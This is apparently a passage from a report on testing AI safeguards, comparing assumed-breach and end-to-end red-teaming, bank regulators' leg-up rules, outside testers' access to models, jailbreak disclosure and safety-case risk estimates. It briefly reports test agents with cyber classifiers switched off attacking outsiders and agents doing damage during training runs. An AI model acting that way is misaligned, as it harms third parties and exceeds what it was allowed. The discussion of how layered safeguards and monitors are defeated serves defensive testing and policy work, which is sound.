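Critics can fairly ask what a test proves if the attacker starts halfway in, since almost any system looks bad under those conditions. The security firm mnemonic expects some readers to call one of its own tests cheating. Its red team spent weeks trying to break into a small number of web servers, then asked the client to install a web shell, a program that lets an intruder run commands on a server, and completed the scenario from there. The firm argues that the exercise exists to help the client learn, and that the attackers it was imitating had broken into such servers before. It has a commercial interest in saying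 so, but the alternative was to spend the remaining weeks on the same few servers and learn nothing about the network behind them.

The critics are right that the success rate from an assumed breach should not be reported as the risk from outsiders. In the invented test of the office assistant, the attack succeeded in 6% of trials from the foothold. If the incoming filter stops 99% of hostile emails, and those it misses are no more dangerous than the rest, only 0.06% of an outsider's hostile emails succeed. Reporting the risk as 6% would exaggerate it a hundredfold.

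But a 0.06% success rate may still be too high. An attacker who sent 1,000 emails would have about a 45% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. The company might well block the sender long before that, but its safety would then depend on somebody noticing the attempts. A strong outer layer is most reassuring when attackers get only a few attempts, which isn't the case with email.

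The objection has more force when few attackers could get the foothold. An attacker who knows the employee's address can send the assistant hostile text, but hardly anyone outside OpenAI could read its monitor's reasoning, as UK AISI's testers did. The ECB has a sensible rule that the background information institutions supply before a test must be information an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and no legal or ethical limits. AI testers could apply the same rule to footholds and state how they think an attacker would get each one.

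The opposite objection is that passing an end-to-end test gives false comfort. The strongest evidence for it is the FAR.AI pipeline, which stopped every general attack but failed on 71% of requests when the attack was built layer by layer. Testers also have less time than advanced attackers, who can spend six months to two years on a target by mnemonic's estimate. Its own red teams get four to six weeks per scenario. A system may also pass because a single outer layer happened to catch everything, which leaves the layers behind it untested.

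Regulators try to stop firms from overinterpreting such results. The ECB does not grade TIBER-EU tests as pass or fail. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* requires testers to show how far they got in each scenario and give an opinion on what they could have achieved with more time and resources. That opinion is an informed guess, but it is more useful to the firm than being told only that nobody got in.

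Either method can make a system seem safer than it is. In an assumed-breach test, a system that withstands an attack from one foothold may fail against an attack from another, and the developer's list of footholds is never complete. Only an end-to-end test can show directly that the whole system, including its staff, stopped someone trying to get through.

### How financial regulators combine the methods

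Financial regulators have spent more than a decade working out how to get the benefits of both. Since 2014, British regulators have run CBEST, in which accredited firms attack the live systems of important financial institutions. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made similar tests, based on TIBER-EU, compulsory for significant institutions. The article of DORA that covers these tests, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (European Union, 2022), requires one at least every three years, though a regulator can change the interval. Every firm covered by the law must also do more ordinary testing, such as vulnerability scans, code reviews and penetration tests, according to *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA.

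A threat-led test starts from outside in most scenarios. An intelligence firm studies who might attack the institution and how, and the institution chooses at least three scenarios. At most one may depart from the known threats, for instance to try a technique nobody has used yet. The testers then attack live systems while everyone except a small control team believes any intrusion is real. They have to get in, move through the network to their targets and get out.

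#### When testers may receive a foothold partway

The control team can give testers a leg-up if the testers have no other reasonable way to advance. The European Commission's regulation makes this rule law and divides leg-ups into information and access, which can include access to the internal network.

The ECB says the control team should not help testers by giving them direct access to their final targets or by disabling security controls. Either would remove the defences that the exercise is meant to test.

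CBEST calls the same arrangement "de-chaining" because the testers skip a link in the attack chain. The Bank of England wants the test plan to state, for each step, what conditions would justify such help and when the testers expect to need it. The regulator has to agree, and the final report must mention it.

mnemonic asks for the least help that will let a scenario proceed. It prefers information, then assistance with a task, and asks for access only when neither is enough. It also sets a condition for each leg-up in advance. Before receiving the web shell, the team had to spend two weeks attacking from outside without success, and an information leg-up had to fail as well. The red team must make a genuine attempt to find information before receiving it, so that the defenders have a fair chance to notice the search.

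This arrangement tests the outer defences in the weeks before the leg-up and the inner ones in the weeks after it. A test that starts with the foothold provides evidence about only the inner defences, but more of it for the same money.

#### Scenarios that start inside

Some CBEST scenarios do start with a foothold, because they imitate a dishonest employee or a compromised supplier. The Bank of England requires firms to consider such scenarios in every assessment. The testers and the firm agree on the insider's type of account, its access and what the insider would know about the business. The CBEST guide suggests using real user profiles and working devices so that the security staff don't spot an artificial account.

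The foreword to the guide's web edition, the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, explains that these scenarios let a firm test controls inside its network, where defences may be weaker than at the perimeter. The same reasoning supports assumed-breach testing, though the regulators describe it in terms of insiders and suppliers. According to the Bank of England, malicious insiders and compromised suppliers were among the most common CBEST scenarios by 2025.

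The 13 assessments from that year found many weaknesses inside firms' networks. Some firms had not separated critical systems from one another, some gave accounts more access than they needed, and some monitored their networks too poorly to catch an attack early. The Bank sorts these findings by type of weakness rather than by whether the testers had received help, so the findings don't show how much the leg-ups contributed.

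#### After the attack

After the attack phase, the control team tells the defenders about the test. Under the European Commission's rules, attackers and defenders then have ten weeks to replay the exercise together, step by step. They must also hold a joint session, known as purple teaming, which can cover anything the testers didn't get to try. A scenario that ran out of time can therefore still produce some evidence, although the defenders now know what is coming. The firm's repair plan must include a root-cause analysis of each finding.

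### An order for testing an AI system

The regulators' ban on disabling controls makes sense on a bank's live network, but it needs changing for AI because many assumed-breach tests of AI begin by switching off a layer of safeguards. This is a reasonable way to find out what the other layers do if the test runs on a duplicate system with reliable containment. The ban should still apply to any test on the live system.

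With that change, a developer could combine the methods in this order:

1. Replace the model with a script on a duplicate system, and check the containment and the fixed controls.
2. Run assumed-breach tests on the duplicate, starting with the footholds that attackers could most easily get. Use attacks that have beaten the earlier layers wherever possible, then repair and retest.
3. Turn every layer on and attack the duplicate from outside, looking for routes that are missing from the map.
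4. Run a secret exercise on the live system from outside, with leg-ups agreed in advance and recorded.
5. Take any attack that got past an outer layer and use it in the next round of assumed-breach tests.

Some evidence supports each of the first three steps. Jing's tests with scripted actions found faults that no design review had caught, and the incidents of 2026 showed what can happen when testers trust containment they haven't attacked. FAR.AI's results support testing layer by layer, and OpenAI's unchecked routes support attacking from outside afterwards. This evidence shows that each kind of test finds things the others miss, but it comes from a handful of systems, and several accounts are by companies describing their own products.

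The case for the secret exercise rests mainly on experience in banking. The European Commission bases its 12-week minimum on experience with TIBER-EU, and the ECB says experience shows that institutions gain more from a test when they give the testers more relevant information. These are regulators' impressions rather than controlled comparisons, and they come from networks where human staff respond to human intruders. An AI developer can therefore adopt the structure of the exercise with more confidence than the 12-week minimum.

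The order is a matter of judgement. Starting inside lets the developer find and repair obvious failures before paying for a long exercise on the live system. Regulators mostly start outside, so that testers receive help only after they have failed without it. There is a good argument for doing the same with a new kind of AI product, because testers who begin with the developer's map will choose footholds the developer has already thought of, and a few days of attacks from outside might reveal better ones. A developer who is unsure how attackers would approach the product should probably do the third step before the second.

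How often to repeat the tests is also a judgement. Three years is too long for an AI system whose model may change several times a year, since each new model can alter the conditional failure rate of every layer around it. The scripted tests are cheap enough to run after every change to the model, its tools or its permissions. The assumed-breach tests should be repeated after any change to a safeguard or to the model, using newly collected survivors. A secret exercise once a year seems reasonable for a system that could do serious harm. That interval is a compromise between cost and how quickly such systems change, and no study supports it over six months or two years.

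## Who can run these tests, and what can the results decide?

Anyone with an account can attack a public AI product from outside. But only its developer can switch off a classifier, supply an unsafeguarded model or duplicate the system, so outsiders usually need permission to run a test that assumes some safeguards have already been breached. The developer therefore decides who can run these tests, how much access they get and how long they have.

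### How much access outsiders get

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the access that developers could give outside evaluators into three levels. It mainly covers tests of what a model can do without restrictions, but several of the kinds of access it lists are also footholds for testing safeguards.

| Level | Access to the model | Access to the safeguards | When it might be suitable |
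|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use it before release, including a version without refusal training, and read its reasoning | Turn classifiers on and off, and see their design and test scores | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Train it further, and see the probabilities behind its answers | See how the classifiers respond to each text | Large jumps in capability |
| 3 | Inspect and change its internal workings | Test the classifiers separately from the model, and see their thresholds | Models whose release depends on the results |

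Charnock and colleagues think developers could clearly offer second-level access today. As an example, they cite the 2025 government tests, in which Anthropic showed the testers its classifiers' scores. They found no case in which outsiders had third-level access to the internal workings of a commercial model.

The first level is enough to measure one conditional failure rate, because testers can collect attacks that beat the model with the classifiers off, then rerun them with the classifiers on.

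Time may be the tighter limit. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have at least 20 business days. They say that evaluators with less than about three weeks usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests, and tend to find only obvious weaknesses. Those who examined Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, and a test that short could easily miss an attack like the one FAR.AI built against its own pipeline. Safeguard testing sometimes lasts longer, as when AISI spent several months in 2025 attacking successive versions of OpenAI's safeguards.

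### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

Developers can also withhold a model from a tester altogether. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a small group of approved organisations. The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model for pre-release testing, although comparable American organisations had. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch.

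Anthropic declined to comment on the decision, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the report. A week earlier, it had said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes a letter in which AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had the model. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* repeats a Bloomberg report that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation for the restriction.

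The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, said AISI continued to work closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. Privately, officials feared a wider protectionist shift, and some suspected that the White House had asked Anthropic to hold the model back.

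Three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had made such a request to both OpenAI and Anthropic, so that US agencies could review new models first. Kelly's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* explains that the report concerned models launched on 22 September, but an American official said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the request also led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, which is plausible but unproven. AISI had tested Astra only days earlier, so any such policy wasn't stopping OpenAI from giving AISI access at the time.

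The White House reversed its position after 17 days, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list every model, so it isn't clear whether Mythos 5.1 was included.

Critics disagreed about what had gone wrong. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more capacity than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on companies volunteering "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more refusals because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security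 asset. TNW also gives the opposing view that one withheld model may be an exception.

Newton-Rex's argument looks the strongest after October. AISI regained access through lobbying, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to demand a model. British legislation might not be enough, because a foreign government can overrule a willing developer. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in June, but the EU lost it within days because of American export controls, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

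The restriction also matters for layer-by-layer testing. Mythos 5.1 and the publicly available Fable 5.1 use the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter protections for biology and cybersecurity, according to *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Dünya. AISI could attack Fable from outside, as any customer can. Without Mythos, though, it could not compare Fable with a version that had looser safeguards. That comparison would have helped AISI judge how much harm Fable's extra protections were preventing.

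### Would wider access help attackers?

Developers have good reasons to be careful. Charnock and colleagues warn that a tester who learns a classifier's weaknesses could leak them, and that a malicious one could use an unsafeguarded model to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers might also reveal one company's secrets to another. Even a trustworthy tester can do harm. During AISI's tests in July, agents running with their developers' cyber classifiers off attacked outsiders.

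Charnock and colleagues think developers can control most of the risk by vetting testers and limiting what each one receives. A developer can keep the model on its own servers, give testers accounts that expire, record everything they do, and let them read sensitive documents only on its premises. These measures, which other industries already use, protect the model well. But a tester who learns how to beat a classifier will still know how after the test ends, so the developer still has to rely on contracts and trust.

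Vetting also excludes most of the people who might find a weakness. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes what happens when they try to report one. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign agreements that stop them from discussing their findings without permission. Anthropic's agreement covers even weaknesses it has fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting vulnerabilities. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

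Developers also grade the severity of these reports themselves, often using criteria they don't publish. A company that advertises surviving outside tests has an incentive to grade a successful attack as minor.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose disclosure in stages, as in conventional cybersecurity. The researcher tells the developer, any other affected developers and the government, then waits for a limited period while the developers repair the weakness. After that, the researcher may describe the finding in general terms but keeps the full prompts and harmful outputs secret. An independent clearinghouse would vet the people who submit reports, grade the reports by a common standard and publish how long repairs take. It would be modelled on CERT/CC, an American centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988.

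Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in better access. Google objects that fixing jailbreaks takes long, cross-disciplinary work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can block some entire classes of jailbreak with a few examples. Both can be right. Government testers found weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards in 2025, and Anthropic patched some of them but had to redesign the safeguards to deal with another. A fixed waiting period could therefore expire too soon for the hardest cases, so the clearinghouse would need a way to extend it.

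Anthropic has tried a more open arrangement for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can publish it once they and Anthropic have agreed on the timing. Developers could handle results for individual layers in the same way, publishing a layer's conditional failure rate after repairing the layer, when the figure no longer directs attackers to a weak point.

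### From a red team's hours to an estimate of risk

A failure rate alone can't show whether a system is safe enough to release. One way to decide is to write a *safety case*, which the UK Ministry of Defence defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment (quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*). The method comes from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

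In the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the top claim is that the AI assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a threshold. The developer might measure harm in expected deaths or financial damage per year. The developer supports the top claim with narrower ones, such as that the assistant is dangerous only because it could help novices along one path to such harm, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

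The main evidence comes from a red team. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps of a real project, and the red-teamers try to get useful answers. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from an unsafeguarded model. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. It then combines and extends these curves to estimate *E*(*r*), the evasion time in the earlier equation.

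The developer turns the resulting delay into a yearly risk:

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how long people persist, and *p*(*t*) is the probability that somebody who persists for time *t* succeeds. The developer calculates *R* with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds, and the developer compares it with *T*.

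To extend the earlier invented example, suppose that 100 novices a year attempt the project. Each has a 1% chance of success if he persists until he has answers to all 60 requests, and almost none before that. With an unsafeguarded assistant, he has all the answers on day 30, when 40 of the 100 are still trying. Safeguards that delay him by 45 days move this to day 75, when only five are left. Expected successes fall from 0.4 to 0.05 a year. If 0.01 successes a year were expected without any assistant, the safeguarded assistant adds 0.04. A developer whose threshold was equivalent to 0.1 successes a year could release it.

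### Where a conditional failure rate would enter

The 45 days in this example might come from tests of individual layers, whose results the AI Security Institute suggests combining. Suppose that each try takes a novice *h* days, that he has to beat two layers and that he keeps trying until something works. His average delay is then

$$E(r) = \frac{rh}{P(F_1) \times P(F_2 \mid F_1)}$$

A developer who assumes that the layers fail independently would use layer 2's ordinary miss rate instead of the conditional failure rate, $P(F_2 \mid F_1)$. In the earlier example of two layers with identical weaknesses, the ordinary rate was 5% and the conditional rate was about 34%. Using the conditional rate reduces the estimated delay from 45 days to about seven.

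| Assumption about the two layers | Days lost to safeguards | Day on which he has all the answers | Novices still trying | Successes added per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 45 | 75 | 5 | 0.04 |
| Conditional rate measured | 7 | 37 | 30 | 0.29 |

The added risk is now almost three times the threshold, so the developer should not release the assistant. The safeguards and their separate test scores are the same in both rows.

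This formula assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak spends most of his time finding it and then gets the remaining answers with little effort, so a developer would do better to use the red team's actual curves where it has them.

Clymer and colleagues mostly avoid assuming that safeguards fail independently, because their main evaluation runs refusal training and both classifiers together. If these layers share weaknesses, the red team gets through sooner and the curves reflect it. But they still assume independence for account bans, which a different team tests. Adding that team's result to the red team's times assumes that people who are good at jailbreaks take as long to return after a ban as anyone else. They might be quicker, for example if the same black market sells both jailbreaks and stolen accounts. The developer could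 instead have the red-teamers who beat the classifiers also try to get back in after a ban, and use their times.

Two other parts of the safety case resemble assumed-breach tests. When jailbreaks are too rare to test how well the developer patches them, the developer edits one that worked into several versions and gives each to a different red-teamer. These testers start with a foothold, and the test measures the effect of patching from that point. The developer also simulates a universal jailbreak suddenly defeating all its safeguards and calculates how long the risk takes to exceed *T*.

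### What the threshold triggers

If the estimate is above *T* before release, the developer does not release the assistant. After release, the red team keeps working, and the developer has to act before the estimated risk passes *T*. It has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, the risk took three months to reach *T* after every safeguard failed, so a month was enough. They call the one-month figure arbitrary, and it would be far too long if an attacker could do serious harm within days of finding a jailbreak.

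The estimate also depends heavily on expert guesses. If 30 novices rather than five were still trying on day 75, the added risk in the invented example would be 0.29 even with independent layers. Measuring conditional failure rates removes one source of error but doesn't make the expert guesses more accurate.

The choice of red team also affects the estimate. Clymer and colleagues require red-teamers to know at least as much about the safeguards as real attackers would, and to own no shares in the developer. Outsiders can more easily meet the requirement on shares, but they depend on the developer for knowledge of the safeguards. If it tells them too little, they will take longer to get through the safeguards, and the system will look safer than it is.

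### Safety cases for training runs

Their safety case covers an assistant that the public can use, whereas the agents in the 2026 incidents did damage during tests and training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards. It restarted the run on 28 August.

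A safety case for a training run would let a developer set out in advance what evidence it needs before starting or restarting the run. The developer would need to replace the calculation above, because it relies on human attackers losing patience, and OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent. The top claim might be that agents in the run can't reach anything outside the training environment. Scripted tests of the containment could support this claim, partly by measuring conditional failure rates for the network controls. The developer would also need a rule for when staff must stop the run.

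### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to carry out and document adversarial testing. An accompanying code of practice, which developers can choose to sign, gives more detail. As Charnock and colleagues read it, signatories have to assess whether their safeguards work as planned and whether attackers can get around them. They also have to give outside evaluators enough time, at least 20 business days for most tests, and "appropriate" access, which the code does not define precisely.

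None of the provisions that Charnock and colleagues cite requires testing a single layer. The closest one requires letting outsiders study the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, as part of monitoring after release. Studying that version shows what an attacker could do if every safeguard failed, but not which layer would stop the attacker if only one failed.

Illinois's SB 315 calls for independent audits. An auditor can check, without attacking any safeguards, that a developer followed its own safety plan, so an audit adds evidence about individual layers of safeguards only if the plan includes tests of them. OpenAI wants Congress to go further. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on the company's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do.

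A law could require each developer to list its system's layers of safeguards, measure how often each layer fails on attacks that got past the layers before it, and let an outside tester check the results. The layers would be hard to list in the law itself, because developers build their systems differently and change them often.
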